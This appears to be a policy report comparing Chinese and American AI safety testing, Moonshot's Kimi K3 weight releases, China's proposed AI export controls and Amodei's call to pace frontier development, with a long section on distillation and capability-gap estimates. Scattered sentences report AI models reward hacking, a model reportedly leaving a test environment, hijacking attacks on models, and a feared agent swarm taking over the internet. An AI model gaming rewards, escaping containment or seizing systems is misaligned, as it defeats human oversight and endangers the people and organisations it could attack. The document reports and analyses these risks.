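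Chinese models also differ widely from one another. CAICT's ratings ranged from controllable to high risk across just three developers. In CAISI's biology test, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 answered fewer sensitive questions than DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6. Z.ai did not have to give up capability to achieve this, since GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when it came out.

### Whether testers favor their own side

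CAISI has an obvious reason to find fault with Chinese models. It belongs to a department that also restricts exports to China, and its press release on DeepSeek presented weak security and censorship as possible risks to American national security. CAISI's choice of American models and its treatment of filters both widened the gap between the Chinese and American results. Yet it disclosed those choices, and it reported that GLM-5.2 resisted every published hijacking attack, which an agency determined to discredit Z.ai could have played down.

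Concordia has the opposite incentives, because it works in Beijing and needs good relations with Chinese companies and officials. It nevertheless ranks two American companies first and publishes the results in Chinese and English. Claude was also the most robust model on the Beijing benchmark. Patriotism is a poor explanation when Chinese testers rank an American company first, against their national interest. In the United States, the dashboard described in *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, ranked Claude Opus 4.5 as the safest model of its time.

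The agreement is less independent than it looks, because testers borrow each other's tests. Concordia's measures of hacking ability include one from Stanford University and another from Meta. If these tests share a flaw, such as including too few requests in Chinese, testers in both countries will repeat the error. Leading labs can also prepare their models for well-known public tests. Still, CAISI wrote its own private questions on hacking and biology, and models from OpenAI and Anthropic also did better than the Chinese models on the biology questions.

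Chinese and American testers disagree most clearly about political content. Chinese officials who test chatbots for filing want them to refuse certain questions about the Party, while CAISI counts such censorship as a shortcoming. Tests about weapons and hacking don't raise this conflict, because neither government wants the public to get the answers.

### What the scores say about motives

A safety score records what a model did, which could have several causes. A lab whose model scores low may have thought protection unimportant, lacked people to work on it, or had its staff work instead on the political questions that its regulator tests. It may also have published the model's weights, which lets anyone who downloads them run the model without filters. Publishing the weights lowers the score in tests like CAISI's, whatever the lab's reason for doing so.

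Some patterns in the results help to choose between explanations. A shared research culture should change slowly and affect most labs in a country. Yet Concordia saw the risk indices of three Chinese model families rise and fall within a year, and CAISI's results on hijacking went from very poor for DeepSeek in 2025 to fairly good for Z.ai in 2026. Because those are different companies, the change does not prove that Chinese labs improved in general, but it does show that a Chinese lab can build much stronger protection within the same national culture.

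GLM-5.2's results also varied by type of danger. It refused most openly criminal hacking requests but answered many more biology questions than the American models did. Outside demands could explain the difference, since Chinese regulators have begun to press companies about malicious code, while Chinese law does not require tests for help with biological weapons. If Z.ai were indifferent to safety in general, its model would have done poorly on both. But one model is weak evidence, and Z.ai may have had more engineers who understood hacking than biology.

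Poor results on loss of control reveal even less about how much a lab cares, because nobody has a reliable solution. The UK AI Security Institute found weaknesses in every system whose safeguards it tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Alibaba's Qwen team concluded in June 2026 that reward hacking is inevitable when a model is trained for long enough towards an imperfect goal, as Colville recounts in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*. OpenAI has the same problem, despite having far more computing power and safety staff than most Chinese labs.

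## Moonshot's Kimi K3 and the decision to release model weights

On 16 July 2026 the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, a model close to the frontier, and promised to publish its weights within eleven days. In October the company introduced a successor, K3.1 Pro, and said it had deliberately made the model worse at hacking before making it available for download. Eight days earlier, two Chinese ministries had proposed a ban on exporting AI technology that writes malicious code.

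### Two releases in four months

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. In *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot AI admitted that the model trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall, but claimed that it beat the other models tested. An index from the outside testing firm Artificial Analysis supported this, placing K3 third overall and first among open models, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. Moonshot also warned that K3 could be too proactive, making unexpected decisions on users' behalf when their instructions were unclear, but its list of limitations did not cover misuse.

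Moonshot uploaded K3's weights, a 1.56-terabyte download, on 27 July (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). By then, UK AISI and CAISI had found that K3 was well behind the best American models at hacking.

For K3.1 Pro, Moonshot removed cyber-related material from the training data and from the practice environments in which the model learned by trial and error, but kept general coding. The Business Times' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that K3.1 Pro scored 81 percent on the company's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, against 90.5 percent for a similar version without the measures. That is about a tenth fewer successes, and K3.1 Pro still did better than its predecessor. Nobody outside Moonshot has verified the figures.

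Removing training data suits an open model better than training it to refuse, since people with the weights can strip out refusals. If the model never learned the material, an attacker has to find it and teach it. But according to ITHome's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, K3.1 Pro is K3 with further training. It therefore presumably kept whatever K3 had learned about hacking. People can also still download K3 itself.

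Moonshot's stated aim was to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". When it published the weights on 4 November, it also published these scores:

| Test | K3.1 Pro | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Z.ai GLM-5.3 | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 74.7 | Not given | 54.4 | 91.0 | 100 |
| ExploitGym | 20.7 | Not given | 15.0 | 34.5 | 42.4 |
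| Moonshot's internal test | 81.0 | 85.7 | 57.1 | Not given | Not given |

The American models, which nobody can download, did much better on the first two tests, so the unfiltered version might have met Moonshot's standard too. The comparison with other Chinese models is more informative about the effect on attackers. The unfiltered version, at 90.5 percent, would have beaten DeepSeek's model on the internal test, while the filtered one fell behind it. If the scores are right, the measures kept Moonshot from releasing the strongest of these three downloadable models for that kind of attack.

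### Why followers publish weights

A company that isn't in the lead has trouble getting noticed, and free weights attract users quickly. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) reports that Alibaba's Qwen overtook Meta's Llama in September 2025 as the most downloaded family of language models on Hugging Face. That month, 63 percent of new adapted models on the site were built on Chinese models. Downloads measure use imperfectly, since one person may download a model ten times and a large company may download it once and serve millions of customers.

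Z.ai's flagship model was closed in 2024, but the success of DeepSeek's R1 changed its leaders' minds about releasing weights, according to Li Zixuan, a product director at the company quoted in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026). Li also said that a Chinese company has to be open to enter the American market, because "people just don't accept your API", the connection through which a customer's software sends requests to a company's model. With the weights, a foreign bank can run the model on its own machines, so its data never reaches China and no Chinese company can cut off its access.

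Open weights resolve only some of a foreign customer's doubts. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* points out that a developer can release a model's weights without disclosing its training data or development history. A bank could keep its data in-house and still not know what the developer had trained the model to do.

Publishing also helps with recruitment, as DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng has argued. Meinhardt and colleagues find that researchers at Chinese labs see open release as a way to gain standing in the global AI community. A lab that pays less than OpenAI can offer them public credit for their work.

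Releasing the weights also saves on running costs. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for running K3, and American export controls make such chips hard for Chinese labs to get. When a foreign cloud company hosts the model, that company supplies the chips. Outside engineers also make the model cheaper to run. Moonshot contributed code to vLLM, a free program for serving models, so that others could run K3's unusual design efficiently. Chinese chipmakers can adapt their hardware to a published model too, which Cheung and Wang consider one of the government's main reasons for supporting open weights.

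Moonshot still sells subscriptions and API access, so by releasing the weights it risks losing revenue to other companies that host the model. Its licence has become more protective. The Kimi K2 licence of July 2025 added only a requirement that very large products display the model's name. Under the K3.1 Pro licence, a company that sells access to the model and takes in more than $20 million a year must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. The new requirement roughly covers the competitors large enough to undercut Moonshot.

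### Why leaders sell access instead

OpenAI and Anthropic can charge for access to their strongest models. If they published the weights, any cloud provider could sell the same models for little more than the cost of electricity and chips. Closed access also lets a company filter dangerous requests and ban abusive customers. Since a company could keep a model closed for either reason, doing so is weak evidence of concern about safety.

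Withholding a model's weights doesn't fully prevent copying. Michael Kratsios, a US presidential science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distillation, or training K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. If he is right, a competitor could learn a good deal from a closed model by using it.

Many labs don't fit the pattern of closed Western models and open Chinese ones, so national culture does not determine who publishes weights. Meta published Llama, which many Chinese labs used as the starting point for their first models, and France's Mistral has published some of its strongest models. Neither company was leading the field at the time. OpenAI has also released weights, but for a weaker model, gpt-oss-120b, so it gave away very little that customers would otherwise have paid for. In December 2025, 22 models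 from five Chinese labs ranked above gpt-oss-120b on a popular leaderboard.

Chinese companies are also divided over releasing weights. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed. Alibaba has published most of the Qwen family but sold Qwen 3 Max only through its API. In January 2026 Chinese media reported that Alibaba's technical team was arguing for full release while managers gave more weight to API revenue. The dispute may have contributed to the departure of Alibaba Cloud's chief technology officer. Alibaba later released the latest version of its flagship Qwen without weights, according to Ding and Anderson of Bloomberg.

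Baidu moved toward openness instead. Its chief executive had been one of China's strongest defenders of closed models, but the company published the weights of Ernie 4.5 in June 2025, after other companies' free models succeeded. Competitive position and revenue explain the choices of Baidu, Alibaba and OpenAI better than nationality does. Moonshot's choice is harder to explain because K3 ranked third in the world when the company released its weights. A belief in openness may have contributed, but Moonshot also trailed the two American leaders and needed foreign customers.

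### Regulating the model or the service

People who want limits on open weights start from the worst thing anyone could do with them. Once a developer has published the files, it cannot recall them, repair a weakness in every copy or find out who has one. A safeguard that works for 99 percent of users doesn't help much if the remaining 1 percent includes a group planning an attack on hospitals. The UK AI Security Institute, quoted by The Decoder, warned that the hacking abilities of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". On this view, regulators need to test a model before the developer publishes its weights.

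Chinese domestic regulation mostly applies after the weights are released, through the filing system, when a company uses a model to offer a public service. A senior engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that publishing the weights of the largest models changes little, because most people lack the computing power to use them in a way that threatens China. The United States has that computing power but already has stronger models of its own.

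But a criminal group could rent enough computing power. If an AI chip rented for $3 an hour, the 64 chips recommended for K3 would cost $192 an hour, or about $4,600 a day. A successful extortion attack could easily cover that. An attacker may not need to rent chips at all, because other companies host open models and may filter them less carefully than the developer does. The engineer also leaves out countries with weaker defences than China or the United States.

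In October 2026, according to Ding and Anderson, the security firm CrowdStrike said that hackers had used DeepSeek's model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries. This is some evidence of harm, but the attackers might have managed with a hosted version, so the case does not prove that they needed the open weights.

Moonshot's main argument for open models is that they let more organisations find and fix flaws in their own software, including old systems that nobody has checked for years. A hospital or government office may be unable to send its code to an outside company, but it can run a downloaded model on its own computers. Closed models can also help defenders. Anthropic has given only selected organisations access to its Mythos Preview model for security work, but a small foreign company is unlikely to be among them.

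How far this favors open release depends on timing. An attacker can use a newly discovered flaw immediately, while a defender has to write a repair and persuade everyone to install it. Giving defenders a head start would therefore strengthen the case for openness. Z.ai did something similar before publishing GLM-5.3 in August by carrying out security reviews and warning organizations about flaws in their systems.

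China could contain a dangerous model inside its borders more easily than most countries could. Officials can order Chinese platforms to delete the model's files, close public services that use it and block foreign download sites. It is unclear how well these measures would work against private copies, and they would not affect copies abroad. The Chinese state could therefore protect its own public to some degree while people elsewhere carried more of the risk. The American government has less control over what its citizens download. Cheung and Wang find that Washington has no legal tool for restricting published weights. A short-lived US export rule of January 2025 covered the weights of advanced closed models but exempted published ones.

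Some Chinese scholars want rules for the models themselves. Huang Li proposes barring developers from publishing weights that could help someone work out how to make biological or chemical weapons, or find flaws in computer systems. At a Supreme People's Court roundtable in May, Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested three tiers of rules. Ordinary open models would need only filing, while frontier models would face a security assessment and export controls. In principle, developers would not publish the most sensitive technology. By late July, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster was explaining similar ideas to the public.

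### Announcement 48

On 16 October 2026 the commerce ministry (MOFCOM) and the science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies to China's catalogue of banned and restricted exports. MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), usually called Announcement 48, covers 23 AI technologies, along with others in biomedicine and solar power. Six of the AI technologies would be banned from export and 17 would need a licence, according to the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal.

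One proposed ban covers AI-driven technology for writing malicious code and changing it to avoid detection, if the technology can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) lists other proposed bans, including one on high-performance agents for highly sensitive settings and one on services based on large models trained on China's "core data". Technology that helps people discover software flaws would need a licence, because both defenders and attackers use it.

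The core technology of a large model, including its weights and source code, would also need a licence if the model passed any one of three thresholds:

- its training used at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks in the world's top ten on a recognised measure of, for example, performance, usage or safety.

No released Chinese model had reached the first threshold by 20 October, according to estimates cited by ChinaTalk. The largest had used about a fifth of that amount. K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, passes the second threshold, but no model from DeepSeek or Z.ai did at that date. A company could avoid this threshold by building a slightly smaller model. The third threshold is much vaguer, because rankings disagree and the draft doesn't specify an official one.

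The effect on a model above these thresholds would depend on how it went abroad. Xinhua reported the ministry's explanation:

| Route abroad | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Foreigners use it through an app or API | Outside the controls |
| The Chinese company runs it on its own cloud servers overseas | Licence needed, but automatic approval may be available |
| The company installs it on a foreign customer's servers | Licence needed |
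| The company publishes the weights | Automatic licence, normally granted on application |
| The weights were already public | Outside the controls |

The draft reverses the approach of China's domestic rules by controlling transfer of the model while letting foreigners use it as a service. For someone worried about misuse, the automatic licence for publishing weights is the weakest part, because publication is the only route that cannot be undone. But only restricted technologies can get a licence, so if officials decided that a general model wrote malicious code well enough to fall under the ban, its developer could not publish it abroad.

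Safety is only one of the draft's purposes. The ministry says it wants to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. ChinaTalk reads the controls on frontier models and chip design mainly as protection for intellectual property, and those on cyber tools mainly as a matter of state security. The same announcement also includes solar factories, which suggests an interest in protecting Chinese industry. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, presents the draft as a demonstration that Beijing could stop the flow of open models if it chose to.

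The bans and licences were still a proposal in early December. Public comments closed on 15 November, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), posted on 3 December, describes a consultation draft. Since 16 October, however, companies have had to register with the commerce ministry before exporting any of the 40 technologies, including exports they had already begun. This requirement applies until the revised catalogue takes effect. It covers selling a technology abroad, licensing it for use there and transferring control of it to a foreign owner, and the ministry can add other cases.

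Companies register to inform officials of what is leaving the country, which is not the same as asking for a licence. They have to judge for themselves whether the requirement applies, and Akin considers its scope unsettled. The requirement does not seem to have stopped open releases. ITHome's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* relays a report from the state broadcaster's commentary account that, by 22 October, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then published models and licensed them abroad. ChinaTalk notes that companies have a reason to publish large models quickly, because the final rule would not cover weights that are already public.

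### Concern, anticipation or revenue

Moonshot was one of three companies that changed their plans within a few weeks. Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November. Alibaba reduced Qwen's offensive abilities and withheld the latest version's weights. Ding and Anderson link these decisions to the export proposal, but the timing needs closer examination.

Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro eight days after the draft appeared. By then it had completed a large round of training across hundreds of fields and built an unfiltered version for comparison. That work almost certainly took more than eight days, so Moonshot must have chosen to filter the data before the proposal was public. It could still have known that the proposal was coming. In the full text, which ITHome reproduced, the ministry says it consulted major companies in advance. Reuters had also reported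 in July that officials were discussing limits on the most advanced models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu.

Moonshot's earlier conduct doesn't suggest a long-standing concern. In May its technicians called AI safety research "overrated" in front of foreign visitors, and in July it published K3 without announcing any similar measures. Besides the change in the government's plans, any of several events over the summer could have alarmed Moonshot's researchers. Foreign officials tested K3's hacking abilities, a security firm said K3 had left a test environment, and American AI agents broke into real companies.

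They could also have alarmed its investors. Moonshot has raised money at a valuation of about $50 billion and hopes to list in Hong Kong in early 2027, according to The Geek's *Moonshot представила Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). A major attack carried out with its model could ruin the listing or lead to American sanctions. Giving up some hacking ability would reduce these risks at little loss to Moonshot, since ordinary customers mostly want a model that writes good code.

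Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, has given the clearest statement of concern. Yao, who used to work at OpenAI, said in Hong Kong that the cyber abilities of models, and soon their biological ones, would reach a point "where it's actually possible to do harm". The remark is some evidence of what he believes, but it required no sacrifice from Tencent and came in the same month as the release.

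Revenue best explains why Alibaba withheld the weights. The draft would give open releases an automatic licence, so Alibaba had little regulatory reason to withhold the weights unless it expected a stricter final version. Its managers had been arguing for more API revenue since at least January. Revenue doesn't explain as well why the model's offensive abilities were reduced, because a closed service can filter dangerous requests instead, and the change is unlikely to attract many paying customers.

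Later releases could help distinguish these motives. If Alibaba publishes the withheld weights as soon as a newer model replaces them, without further safety work, it was probably protecting sales. If Moonshot puts the cyber data back after the ministries drop or narrow the ban, it probably removed the data to comply. An internal record showing that Moonshot's researchers asked for the filter before July would be evidence of genuine concern, as would a decision to let outsiders compare the filtered and unfiltered versions. Biology may offer the best test of Yao's statement. If Tencent removed dangerous biological information from a model when no rule required it and customers would have paid for the capability, neither regulation nor revenue would easily explain the decision.

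## The call to slow frontier AI and the objection that China would not

Moonshot limited one dangerous ability in one model. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a broader proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026. He called for slower improvement at all the leading AI companies. The usual objection is that Chinese labs would not slow down and would take the lead.

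### What Amodei proposed

Amodei uses "pacing" to mean that companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He wants this now for two reasons. First, he writes that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. Second, he regards the July attack on Hugging Face as a warning to every company. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents with similar faults and greater abilities could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

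When campaigners called for a pause in 2023, Amodei saw little point in it, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behavior. He thinks researchers could now make good use of an extra year or two. Under his plan, each frontier company would give outside evaluators much the same access as its employees have. Anthropic has promised to do this whatever its rivals decide. Companies in democratic countries would also agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult. The hardest step would be an agreement with authoritarian governments, since each side would need some way to check on the other.

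Amodei himself accepts a version of the objection about China. In a passage quoted by Qian, he writes that the American lead limits how far democracies can slow down, because beyond that point projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead. If Chinese labs keep a constant speed, American labs with a seven-month lead could stop for seven months, or work at half speed for 14 months, before the two sides were level. Either way they would gain seven months for safety work, which is less than the year or two Amodei hopes for. He therefore also wants to widen the lead through continued export controls on chips and stronger measures against distillation.

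Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI quickly endorsed the essay. According to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026), President Trump has opposed calls to slow down, saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

### Replies from China

The Chinese government first responded publicly on 14 September, when the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun was asked about Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would endanger the United States. Global Times reported that he criticized "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition". In the quoted remarks, he neither accepted nor rejected slower development.

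The state newspaper China Daily more directly accused the three American companies of coordinating to slow China's progress, win favorable policies at home and keep investors enthusiastic, in passages quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. It added that a global safety framework without China "is not quite global". That criticism is only partly fair to Amodei, who wants an agreement with China but wants to negotiate it from as far ahead as possible. China Daily also called for China and the United States to cooperate on risks that neither can manage alone.

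Global Times quoted several Chinese analysts, all critical of the proposal, which may reflect the newspaper's choice of whom to interview. Zhang Xiaorong, who heads a technology research institute in Beijing, said the leading companies were trying to turn a temporary technical lead into lasting barriers. Liu Dian of Fudan University argued that compulsory tests and audits would slow smaller competitors more than the leaders, who can afford them. David Sacks, a former White House AI official, shared their suspicion. He called the proposal "a regulatory capture", meaning an attempt by companies to get rules that protect them from competition.

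A DeepSeek engineer who had worked on the V4.1 models also rejected pacing, according to a Nikkei Asia report relayed by NDTV Profit. The engineer did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to keep advanced AI open and affordable. This objection is mainly about who would control the technology rather than whether it is dangerous.

Chinese developers, led by DeepSeek and Xiaomi, released 16 models in one month around this time. NDTV Profit presents the number as a sign that they care little about pacing. But DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash two days before the essay appeared, and a company cannot build a new model in response to an essay within a few weeks.

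American companies kept releasing models too. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and then Claude Fable 5.2 after Amodei, its chief executive, had called for a slower pace. Global Times also pointed to Anthropic's huge computing contracts and its plans to go public, which became known the day before the essay appeared. Pacing does not require companies to stop releasing models, so none of this proves that Amodei was insincere. For the same reason, 16 Chinese releases do not prove that Chinese labs would refuse a slowdown that applied to everyone.

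### The objection in three premises

The case against an American slowdown depends on three claims:

- Chinese labs would not slow down if American labs did.
- They could keep advancing without new American models to follow.
- Losing the lead to China would be worse than continuing at the present speed.

If any of these is false, the objection fails or becomes much weaker. Chinese labs that want to keep going may be unable to, and a country might reasonably give up a small lead to avoid a large accident.

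### Whether Chinese labs would slow down

No Chinese lab has much reason to slow down alone during a price war, whatever the Americans do. When DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash, shares of MiniMax and Z.ai fell more than 8 percent in Hong Kong, according to The Business Times' *DeepSeek's low-cost model deals fresh blow to rivals OpenAI, Z.AI*.

The hostile replies are weaker evidence than they seem, because nobody had offered China an equal bargain. Amodei asked American companies to slow down only as much as they could while staying ahead, and he wanted to keep advanced chips from China in the meantime. Someone who rejected that proposal might still accept equal limits on both sides, or might reject any limits at all, and the replies don't show which is more likely.

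The Chinese state has shown that it can delay AI products, as it did with chatbot launches in 2023, and Moonshot has shown that a Chinese lab will give up some of its models' hacking ability. Neither involved slowing AI progress in general. The state may have less at stake at the frontier than Americans assume. In testimony to a committee of the US Congress, Chan said that Chinese policymakers want to spread AI through industry and public services and are not aiming for AGI. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) similarly argues that the idea of a race oversimplifies the two countries' goals. If this is right, Beijing could accept limits on the most powerful models and still get most of what it wants from AI. But DeepSeek's founder wants AGI, so officials would have to impose such limits on at least one leading lab.

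A better test may come when a Chinese lab matches Claude Mythos, the Anthropic model whose hacking abilities led the White House to start vetting frontier models. ChinaTalk reports that Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, expected China to have such a model before the end of 2026. If Chinese officials held back its release, they would show that they were willing to restrict a model near the frontier because of what it could do, but its developer could still train stronger ones.

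### Distillation

Chinese labs might slow down without choosing to if much of their progress depends on American models. Distillation is the best-known form of this dependence. As the Washington think tank CNAS (2026) describes it, a developer sends prompts to one model and trains another on the answers, choosing prompts that target particular skills.

Distillation saves the most effort when the original training took a lot of computing power. Leading labs increasingly use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. If a model solves a difficult programming problem once in 200 attempts, the lab training it has to run all 200, while a competitor can ask the finished model for one solution and train its own model to imitate the steps. American companies now use more than half of their computing power on methods related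 to reinforcement learning, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to the Hindustan Times article *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. The same article describes an experiment in which DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own strongest model, raising the small model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6 to 45.8 percent.

As that experiment shows, distillation is often legitimate. Companies use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models, and OpenAI sells tools for it. The dispute is about taking answers from a competitor's model on a large scale without permission.

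In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. OpenAI and Google published evidence of similar campaigns that month, according to Wildeford and Bearman in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*. Anthropic attributed roughly 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, which leaves about 3 million for DeepSeek and Moonshot together. In September, it accused five Chinese companies of collecting more than 180 million messages in five months, and attributed over 151 million of them to Alibaba. If Anthropic's figures are right, most of the copying in each case came from one company.

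The numbers come from Anthropic, a competitor that wants Congress to act against distillation but is also the company best placed to see how people use Claude. Chinese models sometimes identify themselves as Claude or ChatGPT, but they could have learned this from chatbot conversations posted on the web.

Several leading Chinese labs deny that distillation explains their progress. A memo from Fudan University (2026) interprets the American government's position on distillation as an attempt to keep access to frontier AI and competition over it aligned with American interests. According to Hindustan Times, few Chinese researchers consider training on American models unethical, because the American labs built those models on freely obtained internet data. A norm against copying without permission would count against both the American labs' use of that data and Chinese labs' training on American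 models.

### Other ways of following

ChinaTalk prefers the word "drafting", from cycling, where a rider close behind the leader saves energy by facing less wind. A lab a few months behind can adopt efficiency gains the leader has already proved. It can also buy specialised data and practice environments for reinforcement learning after their price has fallen. It may learn about methods from blog posts, gossip or stolen documents.

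Sometimes knowing that something is possible is enough to help others reproduce it. Epoch AI recounts that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, although little information was public. Several labs also built reasoning models soon after OpenAI released the first one. American followers benefit in the same way, so the advantage comes from being behind the leader, and a ban on distillation would leave most of it in place.

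### How far behind Chinese models are

Estimates of China's lag differ partly because they measure different things. Epoch AI has the longest series, based on an index that combines many tests. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports figures from the UK AI Security Institute, and Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* cites figures from the Norwegian researcher Havard Tveit Ihle. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* gives Stanford University's result.

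| Source | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best models on a combined index, by public release date | Average of 7 months since 2023; between 4 and 14 |
| UK AI Security Institute, in NDTV | Chinese open-weight models with closed frontier models | 4 to 7 months by mid-2026; 6 to 10 for most of 2025 |
| Tveit Ihle, in Hindustan Times | Tests with published questions | 4 to 6 months |
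| Tveit Ihle, in Hindustan Times | Tests with secret questions | 8 to 10 months |
| Stanford, in Business Today | Scores of the best models, March 2026 | 2.7 percent |

Stanford concluded that the gap had "effectively closed". This is consistent with a lag of several months, because a small difference in scores can take a long time to make up. If the best models gain one point every two months, a lab three points behind is six months behind.

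Tveit Ihle's two results suggest that Chinese labs prepare their models, perhaps unwittingly, for well-known tests. The secret tests probably better reflect how well the models handle unfamiliar work. Release dates may also understate the American lead. ChinaTalk would add about two months to that lead, because OpenAI and Anthropic often use their strongest models internally for months before releasing them, while Chinese labs tend to release theirs quickly.

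Each lag in the table measures how long ago the leaders were where the follower is now. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 distinguishes this backward-looking gap from the forward-looking gap, the time the follower will need to reach today's frontier. The forward-looking gap is the relevant one for a slowdown, but it is a forecast and depends on chips, talent and how much the follower can still copy.

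Larger estimates of the lead do not necessarily make a slowdown more acceptable. When Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, nobody had a clear answer. If no lead is large enough, the objection rules out slowing down under any circumstances, and measuring the gap more accurately will not change that. Qian also examines popular arguments that other Chinese strengths, such as electricity, will decide the race. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and extra power is of limited use to a lab without chips.

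### What China would lose without American models

According to ChinaTalk, China is six to seven months behind the United States and would be 13 to 14 months behind if its labs could not follow American work so quickly. The estimate builds on research by the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank. IFP calculates that the leading American labs have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese labs, including what the Chinese labs rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with computing power in the past, this gap should put China about 13 months behind.

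A 16-fold advantage in computing power is four doublings, so a 13-month lead works out to about 3.25 months per doubling. IFP estimates that distillation reduces the lead by about 6.5 months, or two doublings, which is why 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* compares it to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. That leaves a lead of 6.5 months, close to the gap that testers find.

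The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of what American labs would lose by limiting their own computing power:

| American advantage in computing power | Lead from computing power alone | Lead after 6.5 months of distillation |
|---|---|---|
| 16 times (now) | 13 months | 6.5 months |
| 8 times | 9.75 months | 3.25 months |
| 4 times | 6.5 months | None |

American labs would lose half of their lead if they gave up half of their computing power, and their whole lead if they gave up three-quarters. The last column is probably too pessimistic, since a follower that has nearly caught up has less to copy. ChinaTalk likewise expects such limits to shrink the American lead but not eliminate it.

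Longer safety tests before release would set the United States back less. If American labs delayed each new model's release by six more months, Chinese labs would also wait six more months to distil it, so the gap between them might hardly change. But American labs would still be building stronger models during the delay, so it would do little about agents that escape during tests, the danger that prompted Amodei's essay.

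Slowing American labs could also slow Chinese labs, which would have fewer new results to copy. Suppose American labs work at half speed and Chinese labs fall to three-quarters speed. A seven-month lead would then last 28 months instead of 14, and American labs would gain 14 months for safety work instead of seven. The three-quarters figure is only an illustration, but it shows how even partial dependence on American results could allow the year that Amodei wants.

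### Doubts about the estimate

The weakest part of the calculation is IFP's estimate of the value of distillation, which rests on scarce evidence, including DeepSeek's experiments with R1. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington similarly concluded that the gap could almost double without distillation. ChinaTalk thinks IFP's figure understates China's total gain from following, because it leaves out cheaper data, theft and shared ideas.

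Others think it is too high. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that answers from frontier models give a new reasoning model a good start but are far from the main cause of Chinese progress, so cutting them off would not slow that progress much. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert finds that the campaigns Anthropic described in February probably had very mixed effects. He adds that outsiders cannot tell how much the labs used Claude outside those campaigns.

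The result also depends on the ratio of computing power. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* puts America's computing power at only five times China's. At 3.25 months per doubling, that ratio predicts a gap of about 7.5 months, which is close to the actual gap and leaves very little to attribute to distillation. The two ratios are not directly comparable, because IFP looked at leading labs, while the lower figure seems to cover whole countries, where many companies share the chips. Still, anyone using the 13-month figure has to justify the 16-fold ratio it is based on.

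Chinese labs might also get more out of each chip. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention is a famous efficiency gain from a lab short of hardware. ChinaTalk doubts that such gains can close the gap, because labs with more chips can run more experiments and can also adopt published Chinese methods.

Events since the summer may provide better evidence. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide more of their models' reasoning and look for suspicious accounts. Anthropic says early evidence shows that distillers are collecting 90 to 99 percent less data, though it expects them to find ways around the new measures. Resellers in China still offer access to Claude through foreign intermediaries, and some sell their users' conversations as training data. Coding is especially hard to protect because a customer has to see the code and the steps the model takes.

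If distillation matters as much as IFP thinks, the Chinese lag should now grow. Tom's Hardware reported in November that the lag might reach nine months, up from three to six (*Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*). But the American government had also made it harder for Chinese labs to rent chips abroad, and Z.ai had reportedly delayed releases as a result. Distillation and access to chips changed at almost the same time, so a wider gap will not show how much distillation contributed.

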